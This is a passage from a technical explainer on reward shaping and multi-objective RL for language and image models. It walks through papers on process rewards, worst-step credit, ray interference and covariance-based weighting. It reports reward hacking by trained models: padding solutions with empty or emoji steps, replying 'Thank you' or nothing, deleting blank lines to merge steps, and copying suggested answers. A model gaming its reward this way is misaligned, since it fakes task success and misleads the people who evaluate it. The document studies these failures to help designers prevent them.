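| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Forward bonus | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potential difference | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the forward bonus, each loop earns a point, so the agent can always raise its return by looping once more before it finishes. With the potential difference, each loop loses two points, as it did under the original reward. Without discounting, no potential can change the total reward for a loop, because the loop ends in the state where it began and the differences along it add up to zero. The reward that made the bicycle go in circles therefore can't be produced by any choice of $\Phi$.

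### What shaping can add to the signal

With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, potential-based shaping changes the reward-to-go at step $t$ from $G_t$ to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. Because $\Phi(s_t)$ is already fixed when the policy chooses its action, it acts like the baselines described earlier and adds nothing, on average, to the gradient of a policy-gradient method that uses full returns. This holds throughout training, so the shaping cannot dominate the updates, but it also cannot supply the 512-fold stronger signal of the ten-step example.

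Potential-based shaping can reduce noise. Suppose the designer knew the current policy's exact probability of success from every partial sequence and used it as the potential. In the ten-step task at $p = 0.5$, a right first step would raise this probability from $1/1024$ to $1/512$, and a wrong one would lower it to zero. If the first step is credited with only this change, a single rollout gives its exact gradient, $1/2048$. With the final reward alone, the policy needed about a thousand rollouts for the signal to match the noise. Later changes can be left out here because they average zero when the potential is the true probability of success. Estimating that probability is itself a hard learning problem.

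*Reward Shaping* cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for methods that learn the values of actions, adding the potential to the initial value estimates gives the same advantages as shaping. The potential then acts as a first guess that the learner corrects with experience.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind converged only marginally faster. However, it was much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, which made it easier to tune. The theorem helps explain this lower sensitivity, since a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential and leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas scaling up an arbitrary bonus can change the best policy.

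### Rewarding gains in image generation

Diffusion and flow image generators start from random noise and remove it over several steps. Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to these models, scores the final image and gives every step the same advantage, so it reinforces a step that spoils the composition whenever later steps repair the damage. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) instead reward each step by how much it raises a reward model's score for the predicted final image. At every step, their method makes this prediction from the current noisy image, using five quick denoising substeps.

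The gains add up to the score of the final image minus the score of the prediction from the initial noise. All rollouts in a group share the same initial noise, so the subtracted score is the same for all of them. Adding up the raw scores instead would change the goal. Suppose the predictions in one rollout score 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, while those in another score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The first rollout has the higher total raw score, 3.1 against 2.7, even though its final image is worse. With gains, the second rollout has the higher total, 0.4 against 0.3.

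Savani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on four combinations of dataset and reward model. Their method learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four and reached a higher final reward in three. Each iteration took longer, but training still reached its target 20% to 40% sooner. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions, their method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68 under standard inference settings. Without prompt guidance, both scored 0.60.

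The gains add up to the goal, but the update doesn't follow their total exactly, because each step gets credit only for its own gain. An early choice that lowers the score now but makes a larger gain possible later is therefore penalized. The paper tested a version that also credits steps with discounted later gains and found no significant improvement, so ignoring later gains seems to do little harm in this setting, where the largest gains come in the early steps. The supporting theory assumes that gains are never negative and that they diminish in a particular way, but the paper doesn't establish either assumption for its reward models.

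### Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

The image generator in these experiments always takes ten steps, but a language model can vary how many reasoning steps it writes, which makes the sum of a process reward model's scores easy to inflate. If $K$ steps have an average score of $m$, the total is $Km$, and the language model can raise it by writing more steps or by replacing difficult steps with easy ones that score higher.

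Even adding a constant $b$ to every step score can change the goal, because it adds $bK$ to the total for a rollout of $K$ steps. If all the scores are positive, padding the rollout with extra steps raises the total, and if they are all negative, stopping early does. With one reward per rollout, adding $b$ to every reward would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

Gao, Xu and colleagues observed this padding in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic, and combined a reward for the correct answer with the summed scores of a PRM. The number of steps and the length of the solutions rose sharply. In one sample, the model began with sensible steps that scored above 0.9, then added steps containing a single word or an emoji, which scored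 only 0.12 to 0.20 each. The total return still came to 146.42.

In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth five points and the process scores had a weight of one. With these weights, 34 empty steps scoring 0.15 each add up to 5.1 points, more than a correct answer. The PRM rated the empty steps as poor, but their scores were still positive, so each one increased the total reward.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

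$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a step that scores 0.98 receives a reward of 0, and an empty step that scores 0.12 receives -0.38. Extra steps can no longer increase the total. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step receives its full score and the final step receives no process reward. These rewards add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow.

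The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set when the model picks its most likely token each time.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| With raw PRM scores, after one epoch | 11.16 |
| With normalised PRM scores, after two epochs | 29.66 |
| With normalised PRM scores, after five epochs | 12.36 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
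| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The raw scores made the model much worse than before training, even though the correct answer still earned five points. Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta help mostly by preventing this damage, since together they add less than one percentage point over rewarding only the correct answer. The paper also reports small improvements for most of the larger and more specialised models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for repetition and excessive length.

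Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but its rewards telescope to the score of the first step, which the model writes, whereas shaping leaves a quantity fixed by the prompt. A model can therefore still gain up to one point by opening with a step that the PRM scores highly.

### Crediting the worst remaining step

In *Stop Summation*, by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), the problem was the kind of step the model wrote. They trained a PRM on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. In one training rollout, the model wrote three "thinking" steps that planned the solution, and the PRM scored them 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The next six steps carried out the plan and reached a wrong answer, and the PRM scored them 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32.

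These scores are reasonable, because the PRM gave negative values to the faulty steps, but adding them up causes a problem. The reward-to-go is 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the three thinking steps and negative for all six solution steps, including the two that scored well. Ignoring baselines, training therefore makes the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. The model would have received 2.71 if it had stopped after the third step, but received only 2.54 for attempting the problem. Models trained this way learned to describe a method in general terms without carrying out the calculation.

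The paper's method, PURE, gives each step credit for the lowest score among itself and the steps that follow. This applies up to and including the worst step of the solution, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

and then adds up the results as usual. The fraction gives more weight to lower scores. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step and the sum becomes the minimum. The experiments used $\tau = 0.1$. Even with a much softer setting of $\tau = 1$, every step in the nine-step example receives negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step. Writing more good steps can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer pays.

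Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With ordinary summation, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. The next table compares the best checkpoints' averages under the worst-step rule with those from training on outcomes alone.

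| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward only | PURE, process reward only | PURE, plus outcomes on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The benchmarks are MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23. Runs that used the process reward needed about 30% as many updates as the outcome-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the combined reward had the highest average, 53.3, but that figure depends heavily on AMC23, where the combined reward scored 82.5 and the process and outcome rewards each scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, the same model averaged 46.0 with the combined reward, 45.4 with the process reward and 45.3 with the outcome reward. The combined reward keeps a clear lead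 on those four benchmarks for the other two models.

The worst-step rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When the process reward was the only signal, the outcome score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell sharply at update 270 while the process reward kept rising, and every run of this kind eventually failed. The models had learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Adding steps can't raise the minimum step score, but omitting steps where the model might make a mistake can. The PRM scores each step without access to what follows, so it gave a harmless opening phrase a high score even when no solution came after it. In the main experiments, the outcome reward on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

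A different baseline for the process reward led to another exploit. This baseline penalised solutions with more steps, and the software recognised each step by the blank line after it. The model stopped writing blank lines, so the PRM treated the whole solution as a single step.

### A test for stepwise rewards

A designer can check whether a sequence could earn more stepwise reward while its final result stays the same or gets worse. If it can't, and the result is pass or fail, the reward doesn't change the goal. For a given prompt, all failures then have the same stepwise total, and all successes share a total at least as high. Adding the reward therefore can't make a policy with a lower success rate score above one with a higher rate.

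A stepwise reward can change the goal when a failed sequence can earn as much as a complete one. In the ten-step task, failed sequences earn partial credit, but this does no harm because none can earn as much as a complete sequence. The bicycle's forward bonus and the summed PRM scores are harmful because riding in a loop or adding empty steps can earn more reward than reaching the goal.

The range of the stepwise total limits how much the stepwise reward can lower the success rate. Suppose the total can vary by at most $B$ and success earns a reward of $W$. Switching from the policy with the highest combined reward to the policy with the highest success rate loses at most $B$ in stepwise reward and gains $W$ times the difference in success rate. The switch can't raise the combined reward, so the difference is at most $B/W$. With Delta, where $B = 1$ and $W = 5$, the success rate might be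 as much as 20 percentage points below the highest achievable rate. With summed PRM scores, $B$ grows with the number of steps, and the bound soon becomes useless.

Designers can run much of this test before training by editing existing rollouts and scoring them again. Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and repeated a middle step, repeated the last sentence or added nonsense steps at the end. They found that a padded solution could still score higher than the original under two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and normalisation by length. Designers can also cut a solution short, merge its steps or replace a difficult step with an easy one. If an agent's reward is the average validity of its calls, they can add trivial calls. Adding nine valid calls to a single failed one raises the average from 0 to 0.9. Such edits find only the exploits that someone thinks to try, and few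 designers would have thought of removing the blank lines.

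## Why can learning easy rewards first set back the hard one?

Training on a combined reward can take a long detour in which the hard reward falls, even when one policy would earn every reward in full and adding the rewards together doesn't change which policy is best. The same parameters serve several skills, so when the gradients of two rewards point partly against each other, a change that improves one skill can damage another. This can't happen in the ten-step task as long as all ten steps have the same probability of being right, because the stepwise and sequence-level gradients then point in exactly the same direction.

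Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) worked out the smallest case exactly in *Ray Interference*. The problem arises when skills that share parameters interfere with each other and the data is on-policy, meaning that the policy learns only from outputs it generates itself. A skill the policy rarely shows therefore gives it little to learn from.

### Two skills and one shared parameter

In their task, the policy sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. Action 1 is right in context 1, action 2 is right in context 2, and a right action earns one point. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly in each context:

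$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ each affect a single context. The shared parameter $\theta_3$ is a general preference for action 1, so raising it helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2. Nothing in the task forces a trade-off, since large values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ make both skills perfect.

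Write $u_1 = J_1(1-J_1)$ and $u_2 = J_2(1-J_2)$ for the slopes of the two sigmoids. The gradients are

$$\nabla J_1 = u_1\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = u_2\,(0, 1, -1).$$

The cosine of the angle between them is $-\tfrac12$ everywhere. If training follows the gradient of $J_1 + J_2$ in very small steps, the skills change at the rates

$$\dot J_1 = 2u_1^2 - u_1 u_2, \qquad \dot J_2 = 2u_2^2 - u_1 u_2 .$$

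The first term in each equation is the progress a skill makes from its own reward, and the second is the damage done through $\theta_3$. At $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = 0.1$, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.09, which gives

$$\dot J_1 = 0.1250 - 0.0225 = +0.1025, \qquad \dot J_2 = 0.0162 - 0.0225 = -0.0063 .$$

The weaker skill gets worse even though every correct action in context 2 earns a full point. Its own reward raises it at a rate of 0.0162, but the stronger skill lowers it at a rate of 0.0225.

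The weaker skill declines whenever $2u_2 < u_1$. If $J_1$ is 0.5, it declines for any $J_2$ below about 0.146. When both skills are weak, the condition is roughly that one is less than half as likely to succeed as the other. Schaul and colleagues call regions where only one skill improves "winner-take-all". They show that a policy starting near zero on both skills has a better than even chance of starting in such a region if all directions from the origin are equally likely.

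### How a small setback becomes a long plateau

The weaker skill keeps falling until the stronger one is nearly perfect. Then $u_1$ shrinks, the damage fades and $J_2$ starts to recover, but very slowly and from a lower level. Once the first skill is fully learned, $J_2$ grows at a rate of $2J_2^2(1-J_2)^2$, which is only about 0.0002 when $J_2$ is 1%.

The table shows numerical solutions of the two equations, starting from $J_1 = 0.5$. In the comparison, each context has its own copy of $\theta_3$, so the skills can't interfere. Time is in the units of the equations.

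| Starting $J_2$ | Lowest $J_2$ | Time to reach $J_2 = 0.5$, shared parameter | Time to reach $J_2 = 0.5$, separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 18 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 1,600 | 54 |

If the weaker skill starts at a 10% success rate, it loses less than two percentage points and takes less than three times as long to learn. If it starts at 1%, it loses more than nine tenths of its initial success rate and takes about thirty times as long. While $J_2$ is tiny, its own gradient is negligible, so context 1 alone determines how $\theta_3$ changes. Half of the first skill's progress comes from $\theta_3$, so each time the log-odds of $J_1$, $\log[J_1/(1-J_1)]$, rise by one unit, the log-odds of $J_2$ fall by half a unit. The log-odds of a skill that starts far behind therefore fall much further before they recover.

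On a plot of total reward, this looks like a quick rise, a long plateau and a second rise. The plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the policy can still improve. When Schaul and colleagues started runs at an average success rate of 10%, a fifth of them passed through a plateau where total reward grew by no more than 0.00001 per unit of time. Runs that began with unequal skills were more likely to hit a slow plateau.

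More skills bring more plateaus. With eight contexts and eight actions, the policy typically learned about three skills before the first plateau and the rest mostly one at a time. Each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The paper suggests two reasons. The last skills start from a very low level because they have been suppressed through all the earlier stages. They must also improve without disturbing the skills already learned, because training quickly reverses any change that hurts those skills.

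### Why supervised learning has no such plateau

In supervised training, the policy is shown the right action for each context instead of having to stumble on it. The parameters and the cosine of $-\tfrac12$ stay the same, but training now follows the gradient of $\log J_1 + \log J_2$. The rates become

$$\dot J_1 = u_1\,(1 - 2J_1 + J_2), \qquad \dot J_2 = u_2\,(1 - 2J_2 + J_1).$$

At $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = 0.1$, they are $+0.025$ and $+0.117$. The weaker skill now improves faster because a correct label changes the policy most where the policy is most often wrong.

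Taking the logarithm divides each skill's gradient by its success rate, $J$. Under reinforcement learning, the strength of a skill's gradient is proportional to $J(1-J)$, which is zero when the skill is absent and when it is perfect. Under supervised learning, it is proportional to $1-J$, which is zero only when the skill is perfect. The extra factor of $J$ appears because the policy must produce a correct action before it can be rewarded.

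That factor also makes a setback slow to recover from. If the first skill is already perfect, reaching 50% on the second takes reinforcement learning about nine times as long from 0.1% as from 1%, but supervised learning only 1.4 times as long. Schaul and colleagues show that learning with the supervised objective never speeds up again after slowing down, so its learning curve has no plateau.

Removing either ingredient eliminated ray interference in the experiments. Using a separate network for each of the two contexts removed the interference between them. Choosing training actions uniformly at random removed the dependence on current skill. Even mixing 10% random actions into the policy's own choices keeps the gradient from vanishing at zero skill. Random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, though, so language models need something like worked solutions or rollouts from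 a stronger model instead.

### When does a reward rise with the combined score?

The two-context equations describe rewards earned on different inputs. A more direct rule applies when one output receives several rewards at once. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) calls it the local covariance law. To first order, a reward improves only if it covaries positively with the combined score, meaning that outputs with higher combined scores tend to do better on that reward.

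The derivation takes three lines. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ for some prompt, $r(y)$ one of its rewards and $s(y)$ the combined score. An idealised update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. (This is the update that best raises the average score when moving away from the old policy carries a penalty.) For small $\eta$, $e^{\eta s} \approx 1 + \eta s$, so with $\bar s$ as the average score,

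$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big].$$

Outputs that score above average gain probability, and those below average lose it. The change in the average of $r$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r] \;\approx\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[r\,(s - \bar s)\big] \;=\; \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s).$$

For a dataset, the covariance is computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. If $s$ is a weighted sum of rewards with weights $\lambda_j$, the covariance splits up as well:

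$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \lambda_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} \lambda_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

A reward's own variance always contributes to raising that reward during training. A hard reward is rarely earned, so its variance is small. Modest negative covariances with a few easy rewards can outweigh that variance and lower the hard reward at first.

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs earn a hard reward, such as one for a correct answer, and 50% earn each of several easy rewards. Each reward is worth one point. A single output could earn all of them, but so far the outputs that earn the hard reward earn none of the easy ones. The variance of the hard reward is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, and its covariance with each easy reward is $0 - 0.01 \times 0.5 = -0.005$.

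| Number of easy rewards | Average combined score | Combined score of a correct output | Covariance of the hard reward with the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | +0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1 | +0.0049 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1 | −0.0001 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1 | −0.0051 |

With three easy rewards, a correct output scores 1 while the average output scores 1.51, so training treats the correct output as worse than average and makes it rarer. No single easy reward does this, since each takes away only 0.005. The number of reward dimensions causes the effect, even though no individual weight has changed.

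The example depends on the hard and easy rewards being mutually exclusive in the model's current outputs. If they were statistically independent, all the cross-terms would be zero and the covariance would stay at +0.0099 however many easy rewards the designer added. If correct outputs earned the easy rewards more often than incorrect ones did, the easy rewards would help. This is the case in the ten-step task, because every successful sequence also has the highest possible stepwise total.

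### A positive start can reverse

The covariance describes the next small step, and its sign can change as the policy moves. Suppose there are two easy rewards that each occur in 40% of outputs and are independent of each other among outputs that miss the hard reward. The hard reward's covariance starts at $0.0099 - 0.008 = +0.0019$, so correct outputs become more common at first. The easy rewards also become more common, and soon the average score exceeds the one point a correct output earns, so correct outputs start to become rarer. Under the idealised update, the share of correct outputs rises from 1% to 1.04%, then falls to 0.95% by the time the step sizes add up to 1 and to 0.04% by the time they add up to 5.

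A reward can also stop improving without ever falling. Suppose 1% of outputs are correct and 50% earn only the easy reward. Both kinds score 1, so each update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 1 to 50. As training removes the outputs that score zero, the share of correct outputs rises from 1% to just under 2% and stays there, even though the hard reward's covariance with the total reward was positive throughout.

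Increasing the weight of the hard reward can make its covariance positive, but only while the weight is large enough. In the example with three easy rewards, doubling the weight raises the covariance from −0.0051 to +0.0048. An output that earns all three easy rewards still scores 3, while a correct output scores 2, so the covariance becomes negative again once outputs with all three easy rewards are common. A fixed weight has to exceed 3 for correct outputs to score highest, unless the model discovers an output that earns every reward.

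### Accuracy, conciseness and clarity

Lu and Jiang trained three small language models (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base) on the mathematics dataset Math500, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They used simple rules to score each reward as 0 or 1 and gave the three rewards equal starting weights.

They compared several established ways of combining objectives. Linear weighting keeps the weights fixed, while dynamic weighting adjusts them during training. The Lagrangian method treats some objectives as constraints, and Tchebycheff scalarisation concentrates on the objective furthest from its target. GradNorm balances the sizes of the objectives' separate gradients, while MGDA uses those gradients to search for a direction that improves every objective. PAMA adapts MGDA to language models.

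All of these methods showed interference on at least some models. With GradNorm on one of the Qwen2.5 models, answers quickly became shorter and clearer, but accuracy suffered. The same happened with linear and dynamic weighting on the other Qwen2.5 model. The Lagrangian method on the first model and PAMA on the second kept accuracy high but did little for conciseness and clarity. Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed little interference and could improve on all three objectives under the same training procedure. The main runs used REINFORCE, and runs with GRPO gave similar results.

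We would expect this pattern from the covariance law. The model can easily earn the conciseness reward with a very short answer, but a model of this size often needs to write out its working to get a problem right. However, all three rewards are based on the finished answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether rewarding every step makes interference worse.

Lu and Jiang report interference even where the objectives did not conflict by the usual gradient-based definitions, which ray interference does not easily explain. With a fixed weighted sum and exact, very small gradient steps, a reward can fall only if its gradient points against that of at least one other reward. Either the conflicts were too brief or too slight to meet those definitions, or the decline came from something excluded by these assumptions, such as sampling noise.

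The covariance law doesn't explain why one model escaped, so the paper also analyses the shape of the optimisation problem and derives conditions under which gradient ascent on the combined score is guaranteed to converge. The guarantee is stronger when the model already gives substantial probability to the best output, when that output scores high, and when the gradients of different tokens reinforce one another. A language model rarely gives substantial probability to any single long answer, so the first condition probably fails early in training on hard problems, whether or not the model later escapes. The paper also notes that individual rewards could still fall even if the combined score converged.

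### Adjusting the weights by covariance

Lu and Jiang turn the law into a method called Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA). For each batch, CTWA measures the covariance between every reward and the weight that the update actually gives each output, after any clipping. It keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ for reward $m$ and compares it with a target $c_m^*$. If the average is too low, the reward's weight goes up:

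$$\log \lambda_m \;\leftarrow\; \log \lambda_m + \eta_\lambda \max(c_m^* - \bar c_m,\, 0).$$

The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 each for conciseness and clarity. The method adds almost no computation because its measurements come from rollouts that training needs anyway. MGDA, by contrast, computes a separate gradient for every objective.

On both Qwen2.5 models, CTWA was slightly less accurate than the Lagrangian method at update 500, but it was more accurate than every other method and scored better than the Lagrangian on conciseness and clarity. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it had the highest accuracy and competitive scores on conciseness and clarity. All three covariances stayed positive for that model, and the weight for accuracy grew exponentially faster than the other two weights.

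Some of this advantage may come from favouring accuracy, since the accuracy target is nearly twice as high as the other two and the linear baseline weighted all three equally. A linear run with a larger fixed weight on accuracy would separate the benefit of adapting the weights from that of giving accuracy more weight.

The rule can also keep raising a weight when no weight would help. A reward's covariance with a standardised advantage can't exceed the reward's standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward earned by 1% or 99% of outputs, that limit is about 0.10, so the covariance can't reach a target of 0.15 and the rule keeps raising the weight. When the model almost never earns a hard reward, it needs successful rollouts, which a larger weight doesn't supply.

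### The same arithmetic without a second reward

The covariance law has an exact version that doesn't require small steps. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for any measurable property of an output, whether or not the reward mentions it. Let $\omega(y)$ be the new probability of an output divided by its old probability. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, so the change in the average of a property $r$ is

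$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\omega r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(\omega, r).$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population under selection. Replacing $\omega$ with its small-step approximation, $1 + \eta(s - \bar s)$, gives Lu and Jiang's law. The exact version works for any optimiser, but computing $\omega$ requires the updated policy, so the equation can explain a change only after the update.

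In one experiment with a single sequence-level reward, an easy behaviour displaced a hard one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across conditions. After 100 updates, the researchers tested whether the model would follow wrong suggestions.

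| Correct suggestions in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With 10% or 25% correct suggestions, or with none, the final effect of a wrong suggestion was close to zero. Models trained without suggestions answered 99% of the test questions correctly, so the models could learn the arithmetic. In every condition, the covariances summed over the updates matched the measured change in suggestion-following to within 0.016.

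The copying models may have got stuck because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, as described earlier. Each question received eight responses. Once all eight copy the suggestion, they earn the same reward, whether the suggestion is right or wrong, and the group produces no update. The model then gets no signal in favour of doing the sum, even on questions where copying fails. Ray interference predicts this kind of plateau, with copying as the skill learned first.

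Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines more broadly which behaviours spread during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reasoning about how to get reward can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

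That hypothesis may matter for easy stepwise rewards. Writing well-formed tool calls is rewarded on nearly every prompt, so nearly every batch reinforces it. A skill needed for one family of problems is reinforced only when those problems come up and the model solves one. If a behaviour spreads more easily when it is useful on many prompts, as in the toy model, general habits have an advantage over specialised skills in addition to being easier to learn.

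### What may not carry over to large models

The skills in the two-context task always conflict because they share one parameter, and any change to it that helps one skill hurts the other. A large network has billions of parameters, and its skills can also help each other. For example, a model must learn to write valid tool calls before it can solve tasks with tools. Schaul and colleagues say that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning and that some systems trained on many tasks show none. To check a suspected case directly, they propose training a separate network for each component on the same fixed data and seeing whether the plateau disappears.

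The covariance law makes the opposite simplification, in that its idealised update changes the probability of each output separately, as if outputs shared no parameters. The ten-step policy has ten parameters for 1,024 possible sequences, so it can't make one sequence more likely without affecting the others. At $p = 0.5$ with only the sequence-level reward, the law correctly predicts that the success rate will rise, but it puts the increase at $0.00098\,\eta$. That is about a hundred times the increase from even the natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the outputs.

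In other cases, sharing could change the sign too. The update equation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on models that collapse onto a single problem-solving strategy, has two terms that the simple law lacks. One is for how strongly training on one rollout changes the probability of another, including rollouts for different prompts. The other is for the noise of each batch.

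Large steps and clipping matter less. The Price equation remains exact for steps of any size. Lu and Jiang prove that a guaranteed improvement remains guaranteed as long as clipping removes only a small part of the update, and their GRPO runs behaved much like the unclipped ones.

Noise is harder to dismiss, because these rates and covariances are averages over every output the policy might produce. When 1% of outputs earn the hard reward, about 92% of groups of eight contain no such output, so their updates depend only on the easy rewards. A covariance of +0.0049 is then the average of many small losses and a few large gains. Luck partly determines whether a run gets those gains before the hard behaviour becomes too rare to sample. In the suggestion experiment, the three runs at each setting differed only in their random seed, yet at 50%, 75% and 90% some learned to copy and others did not.

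## How do partial rewards steer what a model tries?

Luck matters this much because each update to an on-policy learner changes the samples it learns from next. If early updates favour programs that run but print the wrong answer, later batches contain more of those programs and fewer of all others, including the occasional correct one.

Partial rewards, which give some credit to an output that is only partly right, affect this loop. Most experiments that compare partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward give one score at the end, so they don't test the effect of reward timing.

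### Reinforcement usually narrows the search

The standard measure of variety in a policy's choices is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is zero when the policy always picks the same token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a feedback loop that lowers entropy. Reinforcing successful outputs concentrates probability on them, the more concentrated policy produces fewer new kinds of successful output, and training then reinforces an even narrower set.

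Measurements mostly show that a model's outputs become less varied during RL training. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) found that token entropy declined steadily in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models under ordinary GRPO. Adding a reward for unusual solutions kept entropy higher and steadier. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that outputs grew more alike in meaning and style as training went on.

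*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that a sequence-level reward for correctness also lowers entropy, especially at tokens where a solution could branch, because those choices correlate most strongly with success. None of these studies compares entropy under partial and all-or-nothing rewards, so they can't show which narrows the search faster.

The narrowing also depends on the reward and the prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 with random rewards. Entropy rose when they used 10,000 varied prompts and fell slightly when they used 100 mathematics prompts.

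### Partial credit for behaviour that starts out rare

The case for splitting a reward is strongest when the policy almost never produces the full behaviour, because partial credit can make near misses more common until some attempts succeed.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* applies this idea to mathematics problems with success rates near zero. It rewards a model for reaching intermediate results, such as a lemma, that appear in a reference solution. Training on the final answer alone made no progress, but the partial reward raised the success rate when the model had a larger token budget at test time. To keep failed attempts from outscoring successful ones, the method awards all the intermediate points to any attempt that reaches the answer, even if it solves the problem differently.

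Clay and colleagues varied how rare the target behaviour was at the start. In one task, a model had to produce a specific fourteen-word film quotation. The all-or-nothing reward gave credit only for text containing the exact quotation, with a deduction for extra words. The partial reward used edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. If $D$ is the edit distance between the output and the target, and $n$ is the length of the longer string, the reward is $1 - D/n$.

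| Model | Exact matches before training (%) | After all-or-nothing reward (%) | After edit-distance reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit made the largest difference for Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about one success in 200 attempts. Qwen2-7B didn't need it. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and neither reward changed that.

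Edit distance also adds little reward for correcting the last few wrong characters. The target is 68 characters long and leaves out the apostrophe in "you're". An output that differs only by including the apostrophe earns $1 - 1/69 \approx 0.986$ but doesn't count as an exact match. When Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to produce the quotation more often, the edit-distance reward led to fewer exact matches than the all-or-nothing reward.

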